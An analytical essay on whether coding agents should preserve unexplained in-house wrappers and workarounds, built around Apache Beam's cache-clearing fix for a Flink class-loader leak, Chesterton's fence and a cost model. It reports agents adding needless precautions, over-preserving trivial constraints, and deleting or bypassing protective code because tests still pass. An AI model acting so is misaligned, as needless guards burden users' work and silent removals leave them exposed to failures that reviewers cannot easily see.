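# In-house wrappers and workarounds as stored knowledge: should coding agents preserve them?

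## What in-house wrappers and workarounds are, and how a coding agent meets them

An in-house layer is code that a software team or a single user wrote to sit between their own work and an outside library, service or tool. Some layers make an awkward library easier to use. Many others are a few lines that someone added after a failure, such as a server dropping connections or a new release breaking an old file format, to prevent a repeat. The code often remains after people have forgotten the failure. Those who knew about it change jobs, nobody opens the bug report, and the next reader of the code finds a step with no visible purpose.

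That reader may now be a coding agent, a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it judges a task done. The software that gives the model its tools, instructions and limits is called a harness. An agent that finds an unexplained wrapper or workaround can use it, bypass it, rewrite it or delete it as redundant. The right choice depends on whether the old failure can still occur, which the files available to the agent may not show.

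### Wrappers, shims, workarounds and personal scripts

A wrapper is a function, class or script that calls something else and adds behaviour such as retries, checks or conversions. *How do Programmers Fix Bugs as Workarounds?*, by Yan, Zhong and colleagues, describes one that the search platform Solr uses around ZooKeeper, a storage service that handles large files poorly. The wrapper keeps a file's metadata in ZooKeeper and stores the contents elsewhere.

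A shim is a small piece of code that makes two incompatible versions or interfaces work together. For example, a three-line module might still offer the function `load_config` after a library has renamed it to `read_config`, so that older programs keep running.

A workaround is code that avoids a problem without fixing its cause. When version 2.4.0 of a testing library broke the build of Thrift, a framework for services in several programming languages, Thrift's programmers restricted the build to earlier versions. (Yan and colleagues use the word more widely. For them a workaround is any bug report whose problem the programmers bypassed, even by changing a setting or the documentation.)

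Users also wrap command-line tools in their own scripts. For example, a script called `push-site` might run the copying tool `rsync` with a speed limit because a full-speed upload once took down the office connection. Such scripts are easy to overlook because they often sit in a home directory outside the project, and an agent that has seen `rsync` thousands of times in training can run it directly.

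The categories overlap (Solr's wrapper is also a workaround), and the form of a layer is a poor guide to its purpose. *Improving the Learnability of Machine Learning APIs by Semi-Automated API Wrapping* (2022) proposes wrappers that provide a smaller interface. Its analysis of 41,867 programs found that removing 47% of a machine-learning library's functions and 57% of its parameters would affect none of them. An agent that called the library directly would lose some convenience but would not bring back an old crash. By contrast, JBoss' *Memory leak when doing deploy/undeploy app using REST and JPA* includes a class that a user wrote for an application server to clear a cache at shutdown. The class accesses a private field of another library, which looks destructive, but its name, `MemoryLeakFixer`, and the issue number in its log message indicate its purpose.

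What a team learns from a failure (its failure knowledge) includes the condition that triggers the failure, the effect, and whatever prevents it. A wrapper or workaround has to contain the prevention, because that is the part that runs. The code records the condition and the effect only if somebody writes them into a name, a comment or a test. *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) treats code as a medium that stores knowledge, and separates what programmers copy from a written source, such as a constant from a physics table, from what they have "learned by execution". Programmers gain this second kind by running code in the real world and writing what they observe into the code, with no earlier text to copy from. Wrappers and workarounds written in response to a failure rely heavily on it.

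### A cache that Beam empties

Apache Beam is a framework for processing data in batches or as a continuous stream, and Apache Flink is one of the engines that can run a Beam job. In late 2018 Daniel Harper, an engineer at the BBC, had a Beam job on Flink that kept failing, which he reported to the Flink project in *Job unable to stabilise after restart* (Harper, 2018). The job restarted after an error, failed to get a network connection while restoring its state, and restarted again, repeating this cycle several times within two or three minutes. YARN, which allocates the cluster's memory, then killed the job's processes for exceeding their memory limit. New processes started, and the restarts continued until someone cancelled the job.

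Harper came to suspect that class loaders were leaking. A class loader is the part of a running Java program that loads compiled classes into memory. According to Apache Flink's *Debugging Classloading*, a Flink worker process loads a task's code again each time it starts or restarts the task, so memory fills up unless the old copies are discarded. Java can discard an old copy only when nothing in the process still refers to it. On a test system, Harper saw class memory and the number of loaded classes rise at each restart. A memory snapshot taken after about ten restarts showed several copies of the same classes, most with no objects in use.

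In January 2019 he raised the problem on Beam's mailing list, where the maintainer Michels (2019) answered. By then Harper had reduced it to a job that only read from an artificial source. He capped class memory at 125 megabytes, killed a random worker every sixty seconds, and saw the number of classes climb until memory ran out. The snapshots pointed to Jackson, a JSON library that Beam uses to parse its options. Jackson keeps a cache of type information, which still held references to classes from earlier runs. Michels suggested emptying the cache. Harper added a call that does this to the method that closes a Beam function, and when he repeated the test, Java reclaimed the memory.

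The remedy was not entirely new, since Harper had already found an issue in Jackson's own tracker that seemed to recommend the same call. What the two men learned by execution was that Beam on Flink needed it, and where. Apache Beam filed the problem as BEAM-6460. The change is one of 200 workarounds that Yan and colleagues collected from Apache projects, and its core is short (the link in the second comment is cut down here to the issue number):

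```java
public void close() throws Exception {
  try {
    doFnInvoker.invokeTeardown();
  } finally {
    FlinkClassloading.deleteStaticCaches();
  }
}

public class FlinkClassloading {
  public static void deleteStaticCaches() {
    // Clear cache to get rid of any references to the Flink Classloader
    // See BEAM-6460
    TypeFactory.defaultInstance().clearCache();
  }
}
```

Without the issue number, a reader of `close()` sees only that Beam shuts a function down and then deletes some caches, whether or not the shutdown succeeded. Following the call to the other class shows that the aim is to drop references to a class loader. Neither place mentions restarts, memory running out, or the kinds of Flink installation where this happens. Because caches exist to save time, emptying one looks wasteful. Michels also proposed the same clean-up in the code that wraps continuous data sources,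 and a reader who finds the call twice has one more reason to think it superfluous.

The issue tracker helps only partly in finding workarounds. Apache Beam backported the change to its long-term-support release under a second issue with the same description. The first issue has the resolution "Workaround" and the second has "Fixed", so a search for workarounds would find only the first.

The people involved were unsure what they had fixed. Soon after proposing the change, Michels wrote that it "only cures the symptoms". The job was using Flink's copy of Jackson instead of its own, and he asked whether Harper's cluster had the default setting, under which a job's own classes take precedence. The settings Harper had posted in November show the opposite, `parent-first`. A few days later, Michels commented on the issue that the fault was upstream, in Flink, which leaks class loaders when libraries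 with static caches come in through its root loader, as happens in one common way of running it on YARN. He concluded that Flink should fix this, but that Beam should clear the cache anyway to spare other users. The need for the call therefore depends partly on how each site deploys Flink. Flink loads a job's classes dynamically if the job arrives after the Flink processes have started, and puts them on the ordinary Java class path if everything starts together. An agent cannot tell from Beam's repository which of these Beam's users do.

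If somebody deletes the call, the code still compiles and a pipeline still produces the same output. But on an affected installation, each restart now leaves another copy of the job's classes in memory, until Java reports that class memory is full or YARN kills the process. Harper's job normally restarted once or twice a day and failed severely about three times in six weeks, so whoever removed the line would have moved on to other work by the time it failed. The leak was probably not the only cause of those failures. Connection timeouts drove the rapid restarts, which stopped after his team doubled the size of the connection pool, at least for the week or so that Harper reported on. But the do-nothing job ran out of memory without any connection timeouts.

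### An agent's edit, step by step

Three studies of coding agents' logs divide the work in similar ways, and none has a category for finding out why existing code is there. *TrajMark* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the repository, gets a decision from the model, runs a tool and records the result. The agent explores, searches and reads before it edits and tests. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) labels each turn as locating code, reproducing a fault, fixing, verifying or other. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) sorted the actions in 143,209 runs into ten categories. Their "workspace inspection" category includes both viewing an old commit with `git show` and the agent's checks on its own changes.

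Suppose a user asks an agent to add support for a new streaming source to Beam's Flink runner and to tidy up the shutdown code while it is there. The user describes the result they want but doesn't mention the Jackson cache, because they have never heard of it. This is the first point at which the agent can miss the layer's purpose.

The agent then searches, most likely for words from the request such as "source" and "close". A team can name its classes however it likes, and `FlinkClassloading` contains neither word, so the agent will find that class only if it opens a file that calls it.

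Next the agent reads some of what it found, often in slices. Badertdinov and Golubev found that, in a plain command-line harness, Claude Opus 5 made 57.7% of its file reads with `sed -n`, which prints a chosen range of lines, compared with 6.9% for the older Opus 4.6. A slice can be enough for a task, but in this example a slice containing `close()` shows the call without the comment, which is in another class. The comment points to a tracker and a mailing list outside the repository. An agent without network access cannot open either, but it can still search the version history for the issue number.

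The agent then writes a `close()` method for the new source, which it can model on the neighbouring one or compose from its general knowledge of Flink. For the tidying, it may decide that a `try` and `finally` around a single line is clutter and reduce the method to that line. That would restore, word for word, the method Beam had before January 2019, which leaked. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes code that an agent never found from code that it read but did not use. Both could happen in this request.

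The agent runs the tests. A test that opens an operator, sends some data through and closes it will pass with or without the call. Catching the leak requires something like Harper's experiment, with many restarts in one long-running process and a cap on class memory. An agent could write that test in a few minutes if it knew what to look for. Otherwise, it is likely to conclude from the passing tests that the line did nothing.

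Finally, the agent stops, and some runs end after a change with no passing test. Reviewing the changes before stopping would at least show the agent the deleted call again. How often agents do this varies a good deal. Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness inspected its workspace after the final edit in 12.7% of runs at the lowest reasoning effort and 66.8% at the highest.

### Bypassing, deleting, and keeping too long

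Bypassing a layer means leaving it in place and writing new code that does not go through it. The new source, with its own `close()` method and no call to clear the cache, is a bypass. It does not always cause a leak, because the whole worker process shares Jackson's cache. If another Beam function in the same process still clears the cache when it closes, nothing leaks. Michels therefore wanted the call in a second place, in case the source and function ran in different processes.

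Deleting a wrapper or workaround removes its protection for everyone who relied on it. Rewriting a function has the same effect if the new version keeps the name but drops the protection.

The opposite mistake is to keep a layer that is no longer needed. A layer is live while the problem it guards against can still occur, and dead after that. Beam later moved the cache call into a class named `Workarounds`, which also held a method for restoring a program's standard output. Weaver, in *Multiple environments cannot be created in detached mode*, reported that this method threw an exception on one type of Flink cluster, so a user who had just upgraded could not start a pipeline. Weaver asked whether Beam could remove it, since Flink 1.10 had fixed the underlying issue. If Weaver is right, the method was dead code for teams on 1.10, but it could still break things. The user who reported the exception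 was moving to Flink 1.9, so the method could still be live for that user's team.

Some of these mistakes are much easier for a reviewer to notice than others. A deletion shows up in the diff as a removed line, a bypass shows up only as new code that doesn't call the wrapper, and a dead layer left in place doesn't show up at all.

One view is that agents should leave a wrapper or workaround alone until they have found out what it is for. Another is that they should freely remove unexplained ones, because dead ones take work to maintain and a team can restore a line it turns out to need. A third is that the problem is the missing reason, and that whoever knows it should write it down where the next reader, human or agent, will find it.

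## The case for keeping a layer until its purpose is known

Programmers who think that readers should leave an unexplained layer alone often call their rule Chesterton's fence, after the writer G. K. Chesterton. He had social reformers in mind, above all those who wanted to abolish the family home. In *The Thing* (1929), he imagined two reformers looking at a fence or gate across a road. One sees no use in it and wants to clear it away. The other, whom Chesterton thinks more intelligent, refuses until the first has thought about it and can explain what it is for.

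The argument behind the rule is short. Fences do not grow and sleepwalkers do not build them, so somebody put this one up because they thought it would do some good. Nobody can judge whether that reason was sound without knowing what it was. Chesterton then adds a claim about probability: if something that people like ourselves built looks entirely meaningless, it is "extremely probable" that we have overlooked a whole side of the question. He gives no evidence for this, and the rule needs it. If most mysterious fences were pointless, going away to think about each one would be a poor use of time. (The premise that somebody had a reason is also weaker for code that an agent wrote, which may have had none behind it.)

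Chesterton's rule does allow removal. Someone who knows how a fence arose may conclude that its purpose was bad, that it has become bad, or that the fence no longer serves it. The last case covers a dead layer. Chesterton even thought that Joan of Arc, who knew why women wore skirts, was especially justified in not wearing one. Programmers can miss this if they know only the slogan, which tells people never to remove a fence before they know why somebody built it but omits Chesterton's grounds for removing one. The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down* traces the slogan to a notebook that John F. Kennedy kept in 1945.

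It is less clear what counts as knowing a layer's purpose. Atomic Object's *Chesterton's Fence and Writing Code Comments* describes two developers working on a system they had not designed, which had run out of memory and crashed. They found a step that gathered a whole run's data in memory only to pass it on again. One of them thought it was left over from an earlier design and said it could be removed. They then realised that the step also stopped the system from collecting two items with the same key. They did not expect duplicate keys, but nothing ruled them out. After checking how duplicates would affect the later steps, they still recommended removing the step and planned comments to explain the risk.

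The developers' first conclusion was therefore right, although their first guess about the step was wrong, and the inquiry gave them a safe way to act on that conclusion. But they may have found only a use for the step and not the reason it was built, since catching duplicates could have been a side effect of how it worked. Chesterton treats the use and the original reason as if they were the same. The present use matters more to someone about to delete code, because deleting the code removes that use.

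The rule can also become an excuse for never changing anything. Patheos' *Chesterton's Fence and Frost's Wall* describes its author's mentor, who liked to cite the fence and put the burden of proof on innovators. The author respected this as a general rule but found that the standard of proof kept moving out of reach. A software team could avoid this problem by agreeing in advance on what counts as an adequate explanation of a layer's purpose. For a layer written after a failure, the explanation might cover the condition that caused the failure, the failure's effect, how the layer prevents it, and whether the condition can still arise.

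### Bug fixes that look like clutter

The best-known argument for thinking that mysterious code has a purpose is the programmer Joel Spolsky's essay *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (Joel on Software, 2000). The essay attacks Netscape's decision to rewrite its web browser from scratch, which left almost three years between major releases while the company's market share fell. Spolsky writes that programmers always want to throw old code away because they think it is a mess, and that they are probably wrong because code is harder to read than to write.

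Spolsky's example is a function that only displays a window but has grown to two pages, covered in "little hairs" that nobody can explain. The hairs, he says, are bug fixes. One makes the function work on a computer without Internet Explorer, another handles low memory, and another handles a user who pulls out a floppy disk halfway through. An ugly call to `LoadLibrary` keeps the program running on old versions of Windows 95. Each bug took weeks of real-world use to find and perhaps a couple of days to reproduce and fix, yet the fix might be one line or two characters. A reader who judges the fix by its size will badly underestimate the work that went into it.

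Landley (2007), in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, summarizes this part of the thesis as saying that years of debugging are buried in the old code "and recorded nowhere else". He thinks the advice is mostly good and says it is why Linux kernel developers tend to rewrite code by evolving the old code into the new.

Spolsky opposes complete rewrites but accepts careful cleaning. He says that badly arranged, slow or ugly code can be improved a piece at a time, and he describes a project on which his team did this for several months without introducing new bugs. In *Rub a dub dub* (2002), he recounts spending three weeks cleaning up his company's bug tracker in the same way, making small, logical transformations that kept the code working at every point. He occasionally found a "weird nugget", which was usually an old bug fix, and kept it. This is first-hand evidence that odd-looking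 code tends to have a purpose, but he gives no count. He was also tidying work that dated back to when he was learning the language, so he could recognise a fix more easily than a newcomer could.

A line's origin as a bug fix is good evidence that it once had a purpose, but much weaker evidence that it still does. Hardly any team today has users on Windows 95 or with floppy disks, so two of the four fixes in Spolsky's two-page function would now be unnecessary almost everywhere, though the one for low memory could well still be needed. Code can become outdated because the systems around it change even when the file does not, though Spolsky mocks the idea that code rusts. Beam's helper for restoring standard output, for example, had become a hazard on one type of cluster.

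### What programmers know and the text leaves out

Spolsky locates the knowledge in old code, whereas the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur located it in the programmers' heads. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People who have a theory of an activity can do it well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world and why that part is as it is. They can also see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur held that documentation can't fully convey this theory, because no set of rules can capture how programmers recognize such similarities.

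He supported the view with a case about a compiler. A second group wanted to extend one group's successful compiler to a slightly larger language on a different computer. They received the annotated program, extensive written design discussion, and personal advice from the first group. In several major cases, they still proposed additions that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity, even though the existing structure already offered what they needed and the documentation discussed it at length. Each time, the original programmers spotted the problem instantly and proposed a simple solution within that structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without their guidance. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

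A coding agent that opens an unfamiliar repository is in the second group's position, usually with less documentation and nobody to ask. Naur's case is a reason for it to doubt its own sense that a change is harmless. He points out that programmers can usually make a given modification in many ways that all produce correct behaviour, but that only someone who has the theory can tell which ones fit the program.

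His example also counts against preserving workarounds, though. The additions that ruined the compiler were patches made by people who did not understand the design, and many workarounds are patches too. A team that has the theory of its program might rightly want to remove an old one.

Naur and Spolsky also give opposite advice about a program whose programmers have all left. Naur calls such a program dead, even if it still runs and produces useful results. He thinks a new team cannot recover the theory from documents alone and should discard the old code and solve the problem afresh, at no higher and possibly lower cost. Spolsky would reply that the new team will repeat most of the old mistakes. His argument is stronger for bugs that turn up only in real use, since a fresh design gives no warning of them. Naur's advice makes more sense when the difficulty lies in the program's structure.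 But he expected entirely dead programs to be rare, and a wrapper is not one if its author has left but the rest of the team is still at work.

codepoetics, in *Holding A Theory*, describes a misreading of Naur that is easy to fall into. The author first took him to mean that a program is the material trace of a theory, and found on re-reading that Naur places the theory only in people's minds, which leaves the program as "a sort of dead residue". This matters for the idea that an in-house layer stores knowledge. On Naur's account, Beam's call to clear Jackson's cache preserves an action, while Harper and Michels held the understanding of when it helps. Keeping the line keeps the protection. It does not by itself keep anyone able to say when the line can go.

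Discussions of this kind of loss often turn to tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have not written down, and sometimes cannot put into words. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) observes that someone can ride a bicycle without being able to tell how they keep their balance, and can recognise a face without being able to say by which features. He also cites experiments in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. An experienced maintainer may likewise feel uneasy about a change without being able to say what is wrong with it. If so, asking the person who wrote a layer will not always reveal the reason for it, and a poor answer does not prove that there was none.

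It would be a mistake to rely too heavily on this argument. Harper could describe in detail what made his job run out of memory and which call fixed it. What most teams lose about a wrapper is probably similar knowledge, which somebody could have explained in two sentences but never did. Polanyi himself accepted that study can make some tacit knowledge explicit, though never all of it. If people can explain a wrapper but haven't written the explanation down, that is a reason to be cautious about removing it for now, and at least as good a reason to document it.

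### Uses that nobody planned

A layer can also matter for reasons its author never had. Hyrum's law, named after a Google engineer, is that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, regardless of what its documentation guarantees. For example, an interface might not guarantee any particular speed, but its users still come to count on the speed they are used to. While moving low-level infrastructure, the engineer had seen very simple library changes cause failures in distant systems.

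Suppose a team wraps an unreliable ordering service in a function called `fetch_orders`, which retries when the connection drops. The function also sorts the orders by date, because its author found that convenient for debugging. Years later, the service no longer drops connections. An agent finds the original bug report, confirms that the fault is gone, and replaces the wrapper with a direct call. It has done everything Chesterton asked. But a monthly report elsewhere in the company treats the last order in the list as the newest, so the report is now wrong.

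Taken literally, the law is false. *Validity*, a page of an online Java book, points out that software has more observable properties than there are people on the planet, and that probably nobody relies on exactly how many degrees a program heats the processor. The law is more useful as advice about where to look before removing something than as an estimate of the danger. An in-house layer is also easier to check than a public library, because most of its callers are often in the same repository and an agent can list them in seconds. The agent still has to read each caller to find out which of the layer's behaviors it relies on.

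### Workarounds as signs of a misfit

*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014), a paper on information systems in organisations, draws on more than 300 articles, many of them about hospitals and offices. It defines a workaround, in essence, as a deliberate change to an existing way of working that gets people past an obstacle to their goals. The obstacle may be a rule, a mishap or a shortage, but often it is a misfit between the technology and the work. For example, one company's software could not issue a purchase order for zero dollars, so staff entered a minimum cost of five dollars whenever a vendor offered something for free.

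Another of his examples, from a 1986 study, resembles the problem of an agent that tidies up code. Some engineering analysts knew from experience that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluids, so they entered temperature coefficients as though the pipes were meant to operate cold. Anyone who checked the data against the drawings would have found what looked like an obvious error, and correcting it would have brought back the wrong answers.

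For *How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms* (2025), Zaheri, Famelis and Syriani built three data-entry programs and asked 15 people to enter records, without mentioning workarounds. Of these records, 675 did not fit the forms because, for example, a grade exceeded the maximum or a guest's dietary needs were too detailed for the menu of meal choices. The participants ignored the problem in only 22 cases. In the rest, they altered the data, used parts of the form for something else, explained themselves in a comment box, or left some of the data out.

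If people respond to a misfit this reliably, a workaround is worth reading as information about the system it works around. A manager who simply abolishes it removes the symptom without learning about the misfit that caused it. *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms* describes how an organisation that notices a workaround may instead adopt it as official practice, or change the process or software to remove the misfit. Similarly, a wrapper can be the best available description of what an upstream project needs to fix.

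However, inferring a misfit from a workaround is less reliable than inferring a workaround from a misfit. Zaheri and colleagues created the misfits themselves and watched what people did, so their study doesn't show how many workarounds elsewhere result from misfits. Alter includes workarounds that people use to cheat or to pretend to comply with a rule. In one study he cites, a computerised ordering system in nursing homes blocked excessive doses of medication, and staff bypassed this safeguard by entering several smaller doses instead of discussing the order with the pharmacist or physician. In a factory, engineers installed a "temporary" manual workaround for a new grinding machine, and operators grew so used to it that they prevented its removal. The factory never made full use of the machine.

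Another reason to be careful in applying this research to code is that studies have used the word "workaround" for different phenomena. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019) found this in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, and it casts doubt on some of the theory. Most of Alter's examples also concern what people do at work rather than what programmers write. They support asking what problem a workaround addresses, but they give no basis for assuming that the answer will favour keeping it.

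### When an agent rewrites everything

The developer who blogs as Ayende applies the argument to coding agents in *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, asking whether a component's maintainability still matters if a model can regenerate the whole thing during a coffee break. He imagines a developer who spends a week with an agent, adjusting how a system behaves and reviewing its code until everything is right. When the developer returns six months later for another change, the model rewrites everything because it can. The rewrite discards the context built up over that week, which Ayende considers far more valuable than the code.

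The argument holds even if an agent wrote the old version, because people have since reviewed and tested it, and it has worked for real users under real loads. The replacement has not yet been through any of this, and someone has to check it. Ayende, who reviews changes to a project with more than a million lines, says that reviews get steeply harder as changes get larger, because the reviewer has to understand how the new code interacts with everything else.

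Survival in production is good evidence about a component as a whole, but weaker evidence about any single layer inside it, since a pointless retry loop survives as easily as a vital one. Ayende recommends changing a single piece of code or, better still, writing new code and leaving validated code alone. That protects a wrapper from deletion, but it can encourage new code that bypasses the wrapper, such as a new `close()` method for Beam that never clears the cache.

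In *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, De La Cruz (2026) assumes that AI-generated code does not automatically respect hidden design decisions or implicit constraints. The paper analyses public talks, essays and published research, and does not test any agents.

### What it is worth paying to find out

None of these writers says how much effort a reader should put into one puzzling layer. A simple comparison of costs gives a rough answer. Let p be the chance that the layer is live, L the loss if somebody removes a live layer, K the cost of keeping it for as long as the team expects to run the code, and C the cost of finding out whether it is live. On average:

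- removing the layer straight away costs p × L;
- keeping it without asking costs K;
- finding out first costs C + p × K, because the team pays for the inquiry and then keeps the layer only if it is live.

Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.1, L = 50,000 and K = 2,000, in arbitrary units of currency. Removing the layer costs 5,000 on average, and keeping it costs 2,000. Finding out whether it is live costs C + 200, so that is the best choice if C is below 1,800. Removing the layer without checking is worse than keeping it, even though there is only a one in ten chance that it is live.

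More generally, finding out is cheaper than keeping when C is less than (1 − p) × K, and cheaper than removing when C is less than p × (L − K). It has to pass both tests. With L and K as before, the result changes with p like this:

| Chance that the layer is live | Average cost of removing it | Cost of keeping it | Finding out pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50 | 2,000 | 48 |
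| 0.01 | 500 | 2,000 | 480 |
| 0.04 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,920 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 45,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

An inquiry is worth most when p equals K divided by L, here 0.04, because the expected loss is then the same whether the team removes the layer or keeps it, and the team has no other basis for choosing. When p is tiny, the team should delete the layer unless somebody can find the answer in a few minutes. This conflicts with Chesterton's rule, which forbids deleting a layer before its purpose is known. When p is high, the team should keep the layer and put little effort into confirming what it already suspects.

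The same goes for a layer that is almost no burden to keep. Beam's call to clear the cache is one line that runs at shutdown. Investigating a layer can never save more than K, so a long investigation of such a line would be a waste even if it led to a justified deletion.

All of this assumes that the inquiry gives the right answer. If, in the example with p = 0.1, it wrongly declares one live layer in five to be dead, the expected cost rises by 0.1 × 0.2 × 48,000, or 960, and finding out now is worthwhile only if C is below 840. If it misses three live layers in eight, it isn't worthwhile even when C is zero, and the team should keep the layer. Wrongly concluding that a dead layer is live does less harm, because the team continues to incur the same 2,000 it would have incurred without the inquiry.

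Estimating p is a bigger problem, because whoever does it does not yet understand the layer. An agent that sees no purpose in a line will tend to set p near zero, and the calculation will then favor deletion. Chesterton's remark about overlooking a whole side of the question is in effect a warning against that estimate. Whether the warning is fair depends on how often layers with no apparent purpose turn out to have one, which nobody can settle by argument.

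The rule is also harder to follow when there are many layers. At 500 per inquiry, a team with 300 layers like the one in the example would spend 150,000 on investigation. By this estimate the team should go ahead, because investigating every layer and keeping the live ones would cost 210,000 in total, against 600,000 for keeping them all. But the team pays for the inquiries now and saves on upkeep over years, and engineers who spend months on old wrappers can't do other work in that time. A team that cannot afford the whole job would do best to start with layers that are cheap to investigate and expensive to keep, and leave the others in place for now. An agent with a single small request needs to understand only the layers it is about to change or bypass.

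## The case for removing layers freely

A team deciding whether to keep a layer has to guess most of the gains and losses, and programmers who favour free removal think cautious colleagues guess badly. They argue that an unexplained layer takes more work to keep than it seems to, because everyone who works near it has to read it and program around it. They add that many recent layers never had a purpose, since a coding agent produced them unprompted, and that agents have made layers much easier to delete.

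### Debt and lava

Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds a project up if the programmers soon repay it with a rewrite. Until they do, the time they spend on "not-quite-right" code counts as interest, and enough of it can bring a whole organisation to a standstill. Many workarounds are debt in this sense, because they were the quickest solution at the time and nobody has gone back to them since.

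In a 2009 video, transcribed in *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham said that by debt he meant the gap between a program and what its programmers had since come to understand. He had never meant that a team could write bad code now and tidy it later, which is a common misreading. If programmers only add features and never reorganise the program, he said, it eventually "does not contain any understanding". This could happen even if the program kept every one of Spolsky's old bug fixes.

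But repaying this kind of debt means rewriting the program to reflect what the team has learned. A team that deletes a workaround without finding out what it was for loses that knowledge. So Cunningham's argument supports removing a workaround once the team understands it, which Chesterton's rule already allows and Swizec urges in *Chesterton's true lesson*.

*AntiPatterns* (1998), a book on recurring mistakes in software projects by William Brown and three co-authors, gives the best-known description of what happens when nobody removes anything, a pattern it calls "lava flow". In the chapter, which SourceMaking's *Lava Flow* reproduces, they recall studying a large system that had begun as research. When they asked its developers what a class was for, the usual answer was that somebody had written it before they arrived. They estimated that no current developer understood or had documented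 30 to 50 percent of the code, which turned out on analysis to be left over from abandoned attempts. The developers were bright, but they were afraid of breaking something and not knowing how to fix it. One class in the chapter has a comment containing a guess at its purpose, a doubt that anything uses it, and the warning "It's probably important. Don't delete."

According to a 1998 article in the magazine Dr. Dobb's, programmers who are too rushed or intimidated to analyse old code work around it, and the next programmers to arrive are afraid to touch those workarounds. Caution about one layer can therefore produce several more.

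These are consultants' recollections, and they concern abandoned experiments, which never guarded against anything, so the figure of 30 to 50 percent can't be used to estimate how many wrappers written after a failure are dead. The consultants also warn that removing suspected dead code will introduce bugs, and that finding out which lines are safe to delete is tedious detective work.

Dead code can also do damage by running. In *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule*, the American securities regulator traced a trading firm's disastrous malfunction on 1 August 2012 partly to a function that the firm had left in its order router but did not intend to use. According to *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, Knight stopped using this function, called Power Peg, in 2003, but it would still run if a particular flag was set to "yes". Power Peg relied on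 a counter to stop sending small orders once they added up to the customer's large one. In 2005 Knight broke the function by moving the counter to an earlier point in the code, and in 2012 it made a mistake when deploying new code to the same router.

If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the function could not have run nine years later, which is a strong argument for deleting retired features completely. But the counter was a safeguard, and moving it did harm because the code around it could still run. Partly removing a layer can therefore be worse than keeping it intact or removing it entirely.

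### Code that nobody had a reason to write

Chesterton's rule assumes that somebody put the fence there for a reason, but that assumption now fails for a lot of code. AI generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (April 2026). Engineers approve this code, but, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out, once the agent's session ends, there is no colleague to ask about the change.

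An October 2025 post, *Chesterton's Fence is no more*, concludes that developers can no longer assume puzzling code is there for a good reason. Its author had learned to trust that colleagues write sensible code and to leave the puzzling parts alone, a habit that had prevented production incidents. Then the author found a function that fetched a single value from Redis, a fast data store, through a wrapper that retried on connection errors. It made up to five attempts and doubled the wait after each failure. A few years ago this would have looked like a response to an incident, but a language model had written it and over-engineered a simple call. When Redis is down, the wrapper also makes every call wait at least three quarters of a second before reporting the error.

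There is good evidence that coding agents write needless precautions. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 pairs of programming tasks, with the two versions in each pair differing by one fact. In a quarter of the pairs, that fact was evidence in the repository or the instruction that a certain failure could not happen, such as calls running one at a time or a dependency's version being pinned. Averaged over eight models, agents still guarded against the impossible failure in 30.2% of runs, compared with 39.2% when the researchers removed or reversed the evidence. The other kinds of task, four in all, included precautions that somebody else was already taking or that the user had declined. Across all four, the rate of needless precautions ranged from 11.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5.

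Tests did not reveal most of these needless precautions, since 92.7% of the runs that contained one still completed the task. Developers who rated the results would have accepted 38% of the runs with a needless precaution as they stood, compared with 78% of the runs without one. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes a similar complaint in an interview transcribed in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, where he calls agents "way too over-defensive" and describes them adding error handling that his own code did not need.

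So an unexplained guard in recent code is less likely than before to have come from an incident. It can still be useful, since connections to Redis do fail, and models add retries because many programmers have had that happen. The wrapper in the post may be needed even though it records nothing that happened to this team. That depends on the network and on how a failed read would affect users, not on who wrote the code.

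The post proposes assuming that any behaviour without a test is unnecessary and can safely be removed. This rule could work if a team announced it in advance, because anyone who cared about a behaviour could then protect it with a test. Applied to older code, it would remove many of the layers that matter most. Failures that appear only under real load or after many restarts are hard to reproduce, so programmers often fix them without writing a test. Someone following the rule would delete lines like Beam's call to clear Jackson's cache, because an ordinary test of `close()` would still pass without that call.

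### How accidents turn into requirements

*Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern* complains of nearly the opposite, that agents respect existing code too much. It reports agents adding a fallback to support a "legacy" feature that was one day old and that the user was trying to replace. The post argues that agents follow Chesterton's rule but rarely know why anything is there, because they keep no memory between sessions. A project gains constraints as it grows, and few of them are critical. Later sessions treat them as critical and preserve them, so the code ends up working around many restrictions that don't matter.

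Suppose an agent happens to store dates as text on Monday. On Tuesday the user asks for proper date values, and a new session adds them but keeps the text field in case something depends on it, and writes a function to convert between the two. On Wednesday the user asks for an export, and a third session writes one that supports both formats, with tests for both. The converter, export and tests now look like evidence that somebody wanted the text field.

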